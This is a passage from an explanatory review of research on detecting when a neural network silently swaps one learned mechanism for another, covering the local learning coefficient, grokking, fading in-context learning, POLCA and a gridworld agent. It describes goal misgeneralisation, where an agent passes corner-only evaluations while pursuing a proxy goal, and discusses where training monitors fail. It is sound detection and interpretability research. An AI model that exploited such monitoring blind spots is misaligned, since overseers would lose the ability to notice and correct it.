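The first component mostly tracks general progress and closely follows the loss on the chosen rule. The second tracks the difference between ridge and the discrete predictor. At low *M*, the curves run straight to the discrete predictor. As *M* increases, they bend further towards ridge before turning back, and beyond the threshold they end at ridge. The turning points in the second component coincide with the lowest out-of-distribution loss. The network's predictions of the third, fourth and fifth answers, made after only two to four complete pairs, contribute most to the second component, as one would expect if it measures the choice between the two methods.

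The change of method was detectable on 512 sequences that all use a familiar rule, so nobody had to guess which unusual inputs would expose it. But the change is easy to see only because there are 24 networks to compare, each of which took 3–4 hours to train on a TPU. Someone monitoring a single large run would have no other networks to compare it with.

Bends in the curves can also be misleading, because principal component analysis of a purely random walk produces smooth loops with turning points. Carroll and colleagues trust the bends they found because the out-of-distribution loss changes direction at the same time. The curves also depend on the choice of checkpoints, and evenly spaced ones gave fairly different curves from ones spaced more densely early in training.

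### Why the general solution could come first

Carroll and colleagues use Watanabe's free energy formula to explain why a network trained only to lower its training loss approaches ridge, even though ridge has a higher training loss than the discrete predictor.

The formula follows from the volume law for the coefficient. In Bayesian statistics, the weight of a region of parameter space after *n* samples is the average of exp(−*n* × loss) over that region. Near a solution with loss ℓ and coefficient λ, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of ℓ is *c*ε^λ. Adding up the contributions from every height ε gives

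$$Z \approx e^{-n\ell}\int_0^\infty c\lambda\,\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\varepsilon}\,d\varepsilon = e^{-n\ell}\, c\,\Gamma(\lambda+1)\, n^{-\lambda}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which does not depend on *n*. The free energy is the negative logarithm of this weight:

$$-\log Z \approx n\ell + \lambda\log n + \text{constant}$$

A lower free energy means a more probable solution. Now compare a simple solution with a complex one. Let Δℓ be how much higher the simple solution's loss is, and Δλ how much lower its coefficient is. If the constants cancel, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple solution is

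$$\Delta\lambda\,\log n - n\,\Delta\ell$$

The first term grows slowly and the second grows in proportion to *n*, so the complex solution is eventually favoured whenever its loss is lower. For example, the loss gap might be 0.001 nats per sample and the coefficient gap 50.

| Samples *n* | Δλ log *n* | *n*Δℓ | Log-odds for the simple solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 461 | 10 | +451 |
| 100,000 | 576 | 100 | +476 |
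| 670,000 | 671 | 670 | about +1 |
| 2,000,000 | 725 | 2,000 | −1,275 |

The simple solution is favoured until *n* reaches about 670,000. The odds reverse suddenly, from about 22,000 to 1 for the simple solution at 660,000 samples to about 5,000 to 1 against it at 680,000. Halving the loss gap moves the crossover to about 1.4 million samples.

The formula suggests three regimes for the regression task. With few rules, the discrete predictor has both a lower loss and a lower coefficient than ridge, so training should go straight to it. With more rules, storing them should raise its coefficient above ridge's while its advantage in loss shrinks, so ridge should come first and the switch should come later as *M* grows. With very many rules, the crossover should come after training ends.

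### What the coefficient contributed

Carroll and colleagues detected the switch with the out-of-distribution loss and the trajectory analysis, not with the local learning coefficient. In the main text, they estimated the coefficient only on finished networks, to test the explanation for the switch. They used the network with *M* = ∞ as the example of ridge and the finished low-*M* networks as examples of the discrete predictor.

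The estimates mostly agree with the explanation. For low *M*, the fully trained network's estimate rises with *M* and exceeds the estimate for ridge regression at about the task diversity where networks begin to approach ridge temporarily during training. The loss gap between the two ideal predictors shrinks as *M* grows. However, the estimate for the discrete predictor stops rising once *M* exceeds 32, which Carroll and colleagues did not expect. They suggest that the fully trained networks may only approximate that predictor.

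Another possible reason is that some estimates for the discrete predictor are too low. Low-*M* networks represent this predictor at their final checkpoints, and some sampling runs started from those checkpoints had not levelled off by the end of burn-in.

The appendices track the coefficient through training, which is the more relevant test for a detector. For some of the networks that moved away from ridge regression, the estimate spiked around the step where out-of-distribution loss was lowest. A move from a simple solution to a more complex one would produce such a rise. For larger intermediate *M*, the spike was weaker or absent, although the estimate stayed above that of the *M* = ∞ network until the end of training.

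The coefficient also fell late in training in all the networks. Carroll and colleagues suspect the same collapse of normalisation weights that Hoogland and colleagues found. In the networks where the spike is missing, this fall overlaps with the switch and may be masking the switch's effect on the coefficient. The coefficient therefore worked as an alarm for part of the range, and interpreting it required a comparison network and a date for the switch taken from the out-of-distribution loss.

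### A similar switch with the circuits traced

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied a task closely related to regression and identified the circuits behind both solutions. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each training sequence comes from one of *K* fixed chains, each with ten states and a table of transition probabilities.

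The general mechanism is a form of the induction circuit. It predicts the next state from how often each state followed the current one earlier in the sequence, so it works for chains the network has never seen.

The memorising mechanism identifies the chain instead. The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states, the second attention layer averages these codes over the sequence, and the last MLP layer uses the average and the current state to retrieve the right row of a stored table. When Gibson and colleagues replaced this average with one from another chain's sequence, the network's predictions followed that chain's table.

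At intermediate *K*, the network first builds the general circuit and later moves to the memorising one. Attention in the second layer is focused for the general circuit and spread out for the memorising one, and the boundaries that Gibson and colleagues drew from these patterns match the ones they drew from the predictions. This makes the task a clearer case of one mechanism replacing another than the regression task. The training loss drops steeply when the general circuit forms, but shows only a further decline when the memorising circuit replaces it.

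Their results also complicate the free energy account. When they slowed the learning of only the general circuit, by rescaling some of its gradients, it needed roughly twice as many chains to form, up from about 94. Rescaling gradients doesn't change the network's function or loss, so every solution keeps the same loss and coefficient, and the free energy formula would predict no difference. Gibson and colleagues conclude that this lower threshold comes from a race between circuits, in which the first to become useful reduces the gradient that the other receives. Ridge may similarly come first because it is quicker to learn, whether or not its coefficient is lower.

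### Why ridge persists at high task diversity

If the discrete predictor always has a slightly lower training loss, the free energy formula implies that every network should eventually switch to it from ridge regression, but the networks with *M* of 362 or more did not. Carroll and colleagues consider four explanations and do not settle on one.

One possible explanation is that the network lacks the capacity to store and use so many rules well enough to beat ridge regression. Storage alone seems unlikely to be the problem, since 362 rules of eight numbers each amount to 2,896 numbers, and the network has 2.65 million parameters. Using the rules is harder. In the Markov chain task, Gibson and colleagues estimate that memorisation stops at about 7,000 chains, and a simplified model suggests that this limit comes from the part of the network that turns the identified chain into predictions.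 Removing one hidden layer from that part lowered the limit tenfold. In the regression task, smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds, which is weak evidence for a capacity limit.

Another is that training was too short. At the threshold, out-of-distribution loss was lowest near step 30,000 of 150,000, so the run was not obviously too short. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* also reports similar learning curves for runs of 500,000 and 2 million steps. However, *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks trained on a simpler task, predicting the colours of balls drawn from urns, kept drifting slowly towards the memorising solution even at high diversity.

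The third possibility is that networks lose the ability to change. The normalisation weights collapse at roughly the time when networks near the threshold would have to leave ridge regression, and weights that have shrunk to zero may be hard to bring back into use. The last possibility is that training does not follow Bayesian rules closely enough for the prediction to hold.

### What the formula leaves out

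The free energy formula depends on the number of samples, while training is measured in steps. If each training sequence counted as one sample, the crossover in the worked example would come at step 655 of this recipe. No one has established that this conversion is correct, and steps at different points in training aren't equivalent. In these runs the learning rate rose steadily over the first 50,000 steps, so the network with 16 rules was closest to ridge regression when the learning rate was about 5% of its full value, and the network with 128 rules when it was about 29%.

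Wurgaft and colleagues let the data determine part of the exchange rate. They model a network's output as a mixture of the memorising and the general predictor, with the log-odds for memorising after *N* training steps given by

$$\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K^{\beta}$$

Δ*L* is the gap in loss between the two predictors. Δ*K*^β is the gap in complexity, where β sets how heavily complexity counts. They measure complexity by compressing the code and data for each predictor with ordinary software. They fit α, β and γ to some of the training runs. For regression, the mixture predicted the networks' outputs with an average *R*² of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match, including in conditions they had not used for the fit.

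Because of the exponent, evidence grows more slowly than the number of training steps. With α = 0.5, for example, ten times as much evidence takes a hundred times as many steps. The switch time therefore grows faster than *M*, and it can approach infinity if the two predictors become nearly identical. That would explain why ridge persists, even with no limit on capacity. But this complexity measure depends on already having both algorithms, which the local learning coefficient does not require.

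The formula also cannot explain why a network that groks begins with memorised answers. In grokking, complexity falls at equal loss. With Δℓ = 0, the log-odds for the simple solution are Δλ log *n*, which is positive for any *n* above 1, so the formula would never favour the memorised answers.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that the terms they had assumed would cancel may explain this. Suppose the constants favour the complex solution by 500, perhaps because many more parameter settings lie near it at a coarse scale. With a coefficient gap of 50, the simple solution is favoured once 50 log *n* exceeds 500, at about 22,000 samples. This explanation is possible, but the constants are much harder to estimate than the coefficient.

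### In-context learning that fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found another general ability that training first produces and then removes. Each input contains eight labelled images of handwritten characters and a ninth whose label the network must predict. Three of the eight show the same character as the ninth, so the network can find a match and copy its label. Every character also keeps the same label throughout training, so the network can memorise the labels and ignore the examples.

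Copying labels from the examples and recalling memorised labels can both give the right answer on the training sequences, so the researchers built two tests to separate them. In one, they relabelled the characters at random for each sequence, so only copying works. In the other, the examples don't include the character being asked about, so only memorised labels help.

Accuracy on the copying test rose, peaked and then declined towards chance, while accuracy on the memorisation test rose slowly. Training loss fell throughout. Earlier work with the same settings had stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak, so the decline had not appeared. Singh and colleagues ran most experiments for 50 million steps. They warn that a model could lose an ability in this way without its developers noticing.

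The fading was slower with more characters and in wider networks. The effect of width suggests that the two mechanisms compete for room in the network. Separate tests support this. Wider networks did better when trained on data that only memorisation could solve, but not consistently better when trained on data that only copying could solve.

Over the training lengths tested, a penalty on large weights stopped copying from fading, and memorisation faded instead. This implies that copying needs smaller weights than memorisation, so networks trained without the penalty switch from a small-weight solution to a larger-weight one, the reverse of grokking. The penalised networks had little or no memorisation left, so the penalty did not preserve both abilities.

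These experiments did not include large language models trained on ordinary text, and Singh and colleagues note that natural language has properties that delayed the fading in their tests, such as many rare items. A follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), argues that the two strategies help each other as well as compete. It also found that copying lasts when one of the examples in the sequence is the exact image the network is asked to label.

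## Testing the coefficient on transitions already known

In the regression transformers, the out-of-distribution loss showed when the switch happened, and the coefficient responded in only some of the networks. A fair test of a detector needs a change whose timing researchers know from other evidence. The estimate should move when that change happens and stay still otherwise. Researchers have run such tests on tiny autoencoders, on networks that grok, and on an agent that learns by trial and error to find a reward in a small grid.

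### Six features in two dimensions

An autoencoder tries to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced a tiny one, the toy model of superposition, to study how a network can store more features than it has dimensions. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, used a version with six input features and a middle layer of two numbers. It computes

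$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

where *W* is a 2 × 6 table of weights and *b* holds six biases, which makes 18 parameters. Each column of *W* places one feature at a point in a plane. In the training data only one feature is active at a time, with a random value between 0 and 1. Features at nearby points then receive part of the signal by mistake. Negative biases together with the ReLU reduce these errors and remove the weaker ones entirely.

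Chen and colleagues proved that the gradient vanishes at several regular arrangements of the points, so training can stall there. They worked out the exact coefficient for some of these arrangements. Comparing estimates with these values tests the estimator on a network with a nonlinear step, which the deep linear networks in the earlier accuracy tests lack.

| Arrangement | Output for the sixth feature | Loss | Exact coefficient | Estimate (standard deviation) |
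|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | always zero | 0.0687 | 7 | 7.7 (0.9) |
| Pentagon with a constant | always 1/12, its average value | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.3) |
| Hexagon | depends on the input, like the other five | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.6) |

Two of the exact values follow from counting free directions. With 18 parameters, the coefficient is at most 9. Rotating the whole arrangement doesn't change the output, so one direction is free and the hexagon's coefficient is 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth feature's two weights and bias can also vary slightly without effect, so three more directions are free and the coefficient is 7.

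The pentagon with a constant and the hexagon have the same exact coefficient, although the pentagon outputs a constant for the sixth feature and the hexagon encodes it. A network that moved between them would end with the same coefficient it started with, and only the loss would show the difference. Their estimated coefficients differ by 0.9, which is within the noise, and the estimate of 9.9 exceeds 9, the maximum for a network with 18 parameters.

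To see whether the estimate follows changes during training, Chen and colleagues started some runs near a square arrangement with a high loss, so that the model would pass through several arrangements as the loss fell. They started another 400 runs from parameter settings sampled to fit only 100 examples. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the values calculated for the known arrangements, and the estimate jumped as the loss dropped. One sequence went from a square with one corner switched off to an intact square, then a pentagon, and finally the pentagon with a constant. The separately tuned estimates for these four arrangements are 4.1, 5.8, 7.7 and 9.9.

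The estimate therefore changed at the known transitions, as it should have. But each transition visibly lowered the loss, so an engineer would have noticed it without the coefficient.

The sampler also drifted from high-loss arrangements into lower-loss ones and returned negative estimates. Chen and colleagues fixed this for known arrangements by choosing a step size for each (the values span a factor of 100) and discarding any sampling run that spent more than 5% of its time below the starting loss. They could not do this along a training run, because nobody knows in advance which arrangements the model will visit. With one setting throughout, the estimates for the most degenerate arrangements stayed negative, though their order was still correct.

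### Twenty seeds and a control

Chen and colleagues were studying transitions, so they chose conditions that produce them. A 2026 forum post that has not been peer reviewed describes a harder test on the same kind of model. It reports 20 runs with different random seeds at one setting, each checked for a jump from about 1.81 to 2.00 in effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the weights use. Only about a quarter of the runs had a clean plateau followed by a jump. In those runs, the estimated coefficient was consistently higher at the jump than at randomly chosen moments of the same run.

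The author then added a control with sparsity, the share of the time that a feature is absent, set to 0.3. At this setting the model keeps two features, gives each its own dimension and never makes the jump. A detector of the jump should not respond there, but the estimate drifted about three times as much as at the standard sparsity of 0.7. The post also distinguishes the appearance of features, around step 700, from the later jump in rank, which is easy to confuse with it. The estimate responded to the jump in rank.

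If the result holds, the coefficient fails the second half of the test, because it also moves without a known transition. The result is one author's account of a very small model, with a manuscript still in preparation, so it needs repeating. It doesn't contradict the theory. At a sparsity of 0.3 the model still has to find directions for the two features it keeps, and learning them constrains weights that were free before, so the drift could correctly reflect a mechanism forming. But detection requires telling this from a reorganisation, and the curve alone isn't enough to do that.

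The estimate can also change when the exact coefficient does not. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, fitted polynomials of degree 1 to 1,000 to sets of 500 points, with inputs from −1 to 1, −0.75 to 0.75, or −0.5 to 0.5. The estimates were below the theoretical value for all three ranges, and lower for the narrower ones.

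Lakkapragada suggests that different polynomials may agree on a narrow range, which would make the model more degenerate. This can't explain the degeneracy when there are more data points than the polynomial's degree, because two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. A likelier reason is that high powers of a small number are tiny. For example, 0.5²⁰ is about one millionth, so the loss barely rises when the weight on *x*²⁰ changes, and the sampler can move that weight almost freely. Simply rescaling the inputs could therefore change the estimate.

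Lakkapragada also trained 60 toy autoencoders to test whether the time between transitions depends on the change in free energy. He counted a stretch of training as a transition if the smoothed loss dropped by at least 10% of its total fall. With a cruder detection method, the fitted relationship changed sign, and he called the experiment inconclusive. Even in a model this simple, which transitions count as "known" depends partly on the detection method.

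### The estimate during grokking

Grokking is a harder and more relevant test, because training loss stays nearly flat while a general mechanism replaces memorised answers. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tracked the estimate through this change using only training data. Their network has one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, each of which squares its input. It learns addition modulo 53 from 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs. They repeated the main experiment with 100 random seeds and kept the sampler settings the same throughout.

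Training accuracy reached its maximum almost at once, while accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed low for a long time. During this delay, the estimated local learning coefficient rose to a peak. It fell as held-out accuracy rose sharply, and kept falling after both accuracies had levelled off, before it levelled off too.

The estimate peaks before test accuracy jumps, and most of the useful signal comes from data on which the network's accuracy no longer changes. It is less clear how much warning this gives, because a peak is recognisable only once the curve has started to fall. The published curves are also averages over 100 runs, and an average can show a clear order of events that a single noisy run would not.

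The rise and fall of the estimate fits what Nanda and colleagues found in their transformer, where the memorising weights disappeared only after the general mechanism had formed. The same order of events would explain the curve here, but that is an inference from a different network. Cullen and colleagues identify the memorising and generalising solutions by their accuracy. Plotting excluded loss beside the estimate would test whether the fall follows the loss of memorised answers.

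Cullen and colleagues compared the estimate with a simpler quantity, the Hessian trace, which is the total curvature of the loss. The two curves stayed close together until the end of grokking, and both peaked before the jump, so the trace alone could have warned of the transition. Afterwards, the trace rose while the estimate continued to fall. They interpret this as the network depending on fewer directions but being more sensitive along those that remain. If so, the coefficient provides information after the transition that the trace does not.

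Lakkapragada ran a larger experiment on the same task, with 500 networks. Only 168 grokked, and for these he estimated the coefficient just once before grokking and once after, so the experiment shows little about timing. He was testing whether a larger fall in free energy goes with a faster transition, and found a weak trend in that direction. The 332 networks that did not grok would have made a good control. If the estimate also fell in those networks, the fall would not be specific to grokking.

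### Which solution should have the higher coefficient?

The usual explanation of grokking in this theory is that the network leaves a memorising solution with a high coefficient for a generalising one with a low coefficient. Cullen and colleagues derived formulas that put numbers on both solutions. With *p* for the modulus and *K* for the number of hidden neurons, they are

$$\tfrac{1}{2}p(2p-1) \le \lambda_{\text{memorising}} \le \tfrac{1}{2}pK, \qquad \lambda_{\text{generalising}} = \tfrac{1}{2}K(3p-1)$$

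The generalising formula comes from counting constrained directions. Each neuron has 2*p* incoming weights and *p* outgoing ones. Because the neuron squares its input, doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four does not change the network's output, so one of the 3*p* directions is free. Each of the others contributes 1/2 to the coefficient.

For the network in the main experiment, the coefficient comes out between about 2,800 and 27,100 for the memorising solution and at about 80,900 for the generalising solution. It should therefore rise as the network moves from memorising to generalising, but the measured coefficient falls.

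The two formulas count different things, which may explain the conflict. The memorising formula describes the start of training and treats the first layer as frozen, so it counts only constraints on the second layer. The generalising formula counts both layers and assumes that all 1,024 neurons are distinct. Cullen and colleagues present it as a reference value and note that a trained network may use fewer distinct neurons, which would lower the result proportionally. The result would fall below the top of the memorising range only if the network used at most 343 distinct neurons.

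Their experiments only partly support the generalising formula. The estimate for the finished network rose linearly with both *p* and *K*, as predicted. But the researchers treat the absolute values as meaningful only up to a scale that depends on the sampler, so the linear trend doesn't test the size of the coefficient. Their settings also limit what the sampler can measure, because with *n*β = 30 and a localisation strength of 5, the quadratic formula given earlier implies that a direction counts fully only if its curvature is well above 1/6.

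The evidence that the coefficient falls during grokking is therefore the measured curve, which the formulas don't yet explain. The coefficient may not fall in every task. In a footnote, Lakkapragada mentions a regression task on sine waves in which a wide memorising network had a lower coefficient than a model built from the right waves. He did not present the data, and the two models have different designs, but the result is a reason not to assume that a switch to a better mechanism must lower the estimate. Another reason is that better arrangements in the toy autoencoders mostly had higher coefficients.

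### An agent that looks for cheese

In reinforcement learning, a network chooses actions and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. There is no list of right answers and so no ordinary loss. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, replaced the loss with regret, which is how much reward the agent misses on average:

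$$G(w) = R_{\max} - R(w)$$

Here *R*(*w*) is the average reward of an agent with parameters *w*, and *R*_max is the best possible average.

Their agent is a mouse in a grid of 11 × 11 open cells, and its goal is a piece of cheese. It sees the whole grid and moves one cell at a time. Reaching the cheese after *T* steps earns 0.98^(*T*−1), so slower routes earn less. If the cheese is five steps away and the mouse takes 15, it earns 0.75 instead of 0.92, and its regret for that episode is 0.17. In the main experiment the cheese is in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. There are only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly.

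The agent's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each move in each situation, developed in stages.

| Stage | Policy | Mean estimate (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 (6) |
| 2 | by a shortest path to the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 (47) |
| 3 | by a shortest path to the cheese | 329 (85) |

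The agent learns to head for the corner first because that simple rule often earns reward. The researchers dated the stages by measuring how far the agent's move probabilities, across all situations, were from those of each ideal policy. Because these dates don't depend on regret or the coefficient, this is a cleaner test than one that dates transitions from the loss curve.

Elliott and colleagues trained 25 agents from different random seeds at this setting, and 23 passed through all three stages. The estimate rose rapidly at each transition while regret dropped. This matches their theoretical result, which extends the free energy formula to regret and implies that simple policies with high regret should come before complex ones with low regret.

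The stages also vary with the training conditions as expected. In separate runs at 12 settings, with 14 or 15 seeds each, the agents left stage 1 later when the penalty for delay was smaller. At two settings with the mildest penalty, they skipped stage 2. The stages therefore occur regularly in this task, but not inevitably.

The estimate might only be regret in another form, since one rises when the other falls. Elliott and colleagues checked this by comparing the change in the estimate per unit change in regret between stages 1 and 2 with the same ratio between stages 2 and 3. If the estimate were a straight-line function of regret, the ratios would be equal on average. They differed more than chance would explain (*p* ≈ 0.0001), which rules out a straight-line relationship but not a curved one. The total size of the weights, another simple candidate, rose steadily and showed no stages.

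The estimate was harder to interpret in the rest of training. In every run it declined gradually in stage 3, although the policy and the regret hardly changed. The researchers attribute this to the network settling on a simpler representation of the same policy. They may be right, but they had no independent measure of the representation, so the decline could equally be a false alarm.

Estimation also took a lot of compute. Each checkpoint used five sampling chains of 6,000 steps, with 4,800 episodes per step, for a total of 144 million episodes. Regret causes another problem because it has an upper limit. Once the sampler reaches parameters that make the agent useless, moving further away barely raises the regret, and the estimate then reflects a generic bad policy.

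### Two policies with the same regret

The most telling experiment restricts the estimate to episodes in which the cheese is in the top-left corner. A stage 2 agent always goes to that corner, while a stage 3 agent goes there because the cheese is there. Both take a shortest path and have zero regret, so no measure of performance can distinguish them on these episodes.

Elliott and colleagues report that the change from stage 2 to stage 3 was nevertheless often visible in the restricted estimate, as a spike or a sudden change of slope. They do not say how many runs showed it. The restricted estimates also varied much more than those from the full mix of episodes, both within a stage and between seeds. They think better sampler settings might reduce this variation, but they did not look for them.

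The coefficient could distinguish two agents even on data where they behave alike, because it depends on how an agent would behave if its weights changed slightly. Suppose one agent heads for the corner by default and another follows the cheese. When the cheese is in the corner, disturbing the weights that locate it would do little harm to the first agent but could send the second the wrong way. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet looked inside these networks to confirm it.

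Of these tests, this one comes closest to a silent replacement. In the toy autoencoders the loss drops at every transition, and in grokking the test loss eventually reveals the change. Here performance on the chosen episodes is perfect before and after, yet the estimate often still changes. In practice, both agents would pass an evaluation that happened to contain only corner episodes, although one of them would miss any cheese that is not on its way to the corner. Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, because the agent has learned a goal that matches the intended one only in familiar situations.

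However, the replacement was silent only on the episodes the researchers selected. On the full training mix, regret fell at the same moment, so anyone watching the ordinary training curve would have noticed a change. The researchers could choose the right episodes only because they already knew both policies and where they agree. Without that knowledge, someone would have to repeat the estimate on many kinds of situation and decide which bumps reflect real changes, without a known false-alarm rate.

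It is also uncertain whether one mechanism replaced another. The stages describe behaviour, so the agent in stage 3 might have kept its corner-seeking circuit and added a stronger one for following the cheese. Ablating each circuit at checkpoints on both sides of the transition would settle this. Estimating the coefficient separately for each layer, which Elliott and colleagues propose as a next step, might at least show which layers to examine.

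A small grid leaves much else untested. The outcome of every move is certain, and the main theorem assumes that no path earns more than the best policy's expected return from the same starting point. That condition holds in such worlds but often fails in worlds with chance events. The layout never changes, so the agent never faces an unfamiliar one, and the researchers suggest mazes as an extension. The training method is basic, and the network is far smaller than the language models companies now train with reinforcement learning.

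The grid's small size also made the stages easy to define, because the researchers could list all 14,520 situations, and any change of policy had to appear in at least one of them. A strictly silent replacement would leave the policy the same in every situation, for example if the agent began to work out the same shortest paths by a different calculation. The slow decline of the estimate in stage 3 might be a sign of such a replacement, but it is impossible to tell without a second measurement.

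## Splitting the loss by example and by skill

In the grid world, each estimate of the coefficient took 144 million episodes. Recording the loss on every example in a fixed test set takes one pass over that set per checkpoint, and it often reveals changes that the average loss hides. The coefficient and the circuit-based measures are worth the extra computation only if they reveal something that the per-example losses don't.

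### One curve per task or per token

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained a network on 64 small parity tasks at once, some common and some rare. The loss on each task dropped sharply, generally earlier for the common tasks. The average loss over all tasks fell smoothly, with a transition 22.6 times as broad as the median task's.

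Natural text shows a similar pattern. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed the loss on individual tokens across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. A typical token's loss stays high, drops within a limited stretch of training, and then stays low. They describe each curve by

$$\ell(t) \approx \ell_{\text{after}} + \Delta\,[1-\sigma(k(t-\tau))]$$

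where σ is a function that climbs from 0 to 1, τ is the middle of the drop, Δ is its size and *k* its sharpness. The same tokens dropped at similar times in runs with different random seeds. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the distribution of τ was enough to reconstruct most of the shape of the overall loss curve.

The fit records one main drop per token. If the model later learns another way to predict the same token equally well, τ doesn't change.

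A loss curve can also drop more than once. In another experiment, Minniti and colleagues used 32 tasks that each combine a private parity with one that all the tasks share. The answer is 0 if both parities are 1, and 1 otherwise. A network that can compute neither parity can do no better than predict 1 with probability ¾, which gives a loss of 0.81 bits. Once it can compute the private parity, it can determine the answer half the time and has to guess otherwise, so the loss is ½ bit. The measured loss on one of these tasks paused near ½ bit, then collapsed when the network learned the shared parity.

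Here each drop corresponds to one part of the mechanism, but the researchers knew the parts because they had built the task. Minniti and colleagues warn that a sudden change on a task is not enough by itself to tell whether one new computation has appeared or several have appeared together.

### Splitting the loss by direction as well

One token can depend on several skills that the network learns at different times. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore split each example's loss a second time, by the direction in which the parameters moved. They call the method projection-oriented loss change allocation (POLCA).

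1. Find the main directions. At regular checkpoints, compute the direction in which the training loss curves most steeply, at right angles to the directions already found. Discard any direction along which movement raised the average loss over the whole run.

2. Split the change in loss. Between two checkpoints the parameters move by Δ*w*. For an example *x* and a direction *b*, the contribution is approximately

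$$(b\cdot\nabla L_x)(b\cdot\Delta w)+\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_x\,(b\cdot\Delta w)^2$$

where *L*ₓ is the loss on that example and μₓ its curvature along *b*. If the loss has a slope of −0.5 along *b* and the network moves 0.02 in that direction, the first term lowers the loss by 0.01 nats.

3. Add up the contributions from the start of training. This gives a separate loss curve for every example and every direction.

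4. For each direction, group the examples whose curves have similar shapes. The clustering algorithm leaves unusual examples out. Before this step, the researchers also drop every example whose loss rises along that direction.

They tested POLCA on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add two three-digit numbers, following 5,000 output digits from 1,250 sums. They knew each digit's position and whether it received a carry, so they could check whether the clusters matched either property.

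| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carry digits in a cluster | Clusters with a breakthrough after the loss had levelled off |
|---|---|---|
| Each digit's ordinary loss | 0.514 | 0% |
| Loss split by single parameters | 0.792 | 1.9% |
| Loss split along random directions | 0.902 | 3.1% |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 35.5% |

Clustering on the ordinary loss recovered the digit positions but not the carries. A score of 0.514 is close to chance, because a hundreds digit receives a carry in about half of random sums. The best POLCA cluster consisted almost entirely of carry digits and contained 74% of the carry digits that the algorithm assigned to any cluster.

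However, the 0.973 is for the best cluster from all 50 directions, and the researchers needed the carry labels to pick it out. Someone who had never thought of carrying would have had to recognise the pattern by reading the clusters. Random directions also gave fairly pure carry clusters, so a pure cluster does not show that the network stores the skill in that direction. The high-curvature directions mattered much more for finding late breakthroughs.

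For English, Kangaslahti et al. trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens. Of 30 directions, they discarded 4 because the average loss rose along them. In 22 of the remaining 26, at least one cluster had a simple grammatical description, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. In one direction, a cluster of noun phrases that rename the noun before them moved opposite to a cluster of similar phrases that do not, such as items in a list. Clustering on the ordinary loss revealed breakthroughs only very early in training.

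For English, there are no known correct answers to check the descriptions against. An automatic rule proposed them from parts of speech, and the researchers refined them by hand. The figure of 22 would be more informative with a baseline showing how often random groups of tokens meet the same rule.

Step 4 is a problem for detecting replacement. The decay of an old mechanism should raise the loss along some direction on the tokens it served, while the new mechanism lowers it along another. The split in step 2 could show both movements even if they cancel. But step 4 removes the examples whose loss rises, which could remove the evidence of the old mechanism's decline. A version that kept those examples would be worth testing.

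POLCA also takes more computation and storage than recording the loss, because it requires curvature calculations and closely spaced checkpoints. Kangaslahti et al. expect directions that take less computation to find to work almost as well in larger models, but they tested only small ones.

### Scores for a single skill

If researchers already know which skill matters, they can write a test for it and run it at every checkpoint. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) describes this approach for transformers that solve algebra problems from facts in the input, using a separate test set for each suspected mechanism. The ability to copy a stated fact appeared suddenly, while the abilities to recognise identity elements and rule out impossible answers emerged together without a sharp jump.

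Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, did this for English grammar. They trained a model with Meta's OPT architecture on 100 million words and tested it on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 categories of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other breaks a rule. At every checkpoint they compared the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss per token) on the two sets of sentences. A model that has learned the rule should have lower perplexity on the grammatical ones.

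They then used change-point detection to look for the checkpoint where the scores shifted. Their main method, CUSUM, tries every possible split of the checkpoints, subtracts the average score before the split from the average after it, and picks the split with the largest difference. The second, from the ruptures software library, divides the series of scores into segments that are as uniform as possible.

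| Model's preference | Categories | Average change point, CUSUM | Average change point, ruptures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right early and late | 34 | step 7,351 | step 6,234 |
| Wrong early and late | 24 | step 5,542 | step 6,798 |
| Wrong early, right late | 9 | step 20,367 | step 6,994 |

No category went from right to wrong. Manna and colleagues conclude that the model settles most grammatical distinctions, including many that it gets wrong, by about step 7,000 of 30,800. As further evidence, they report that the sizes of the attention weights in different layers began to diverge between steps 4,000 and 6,000.

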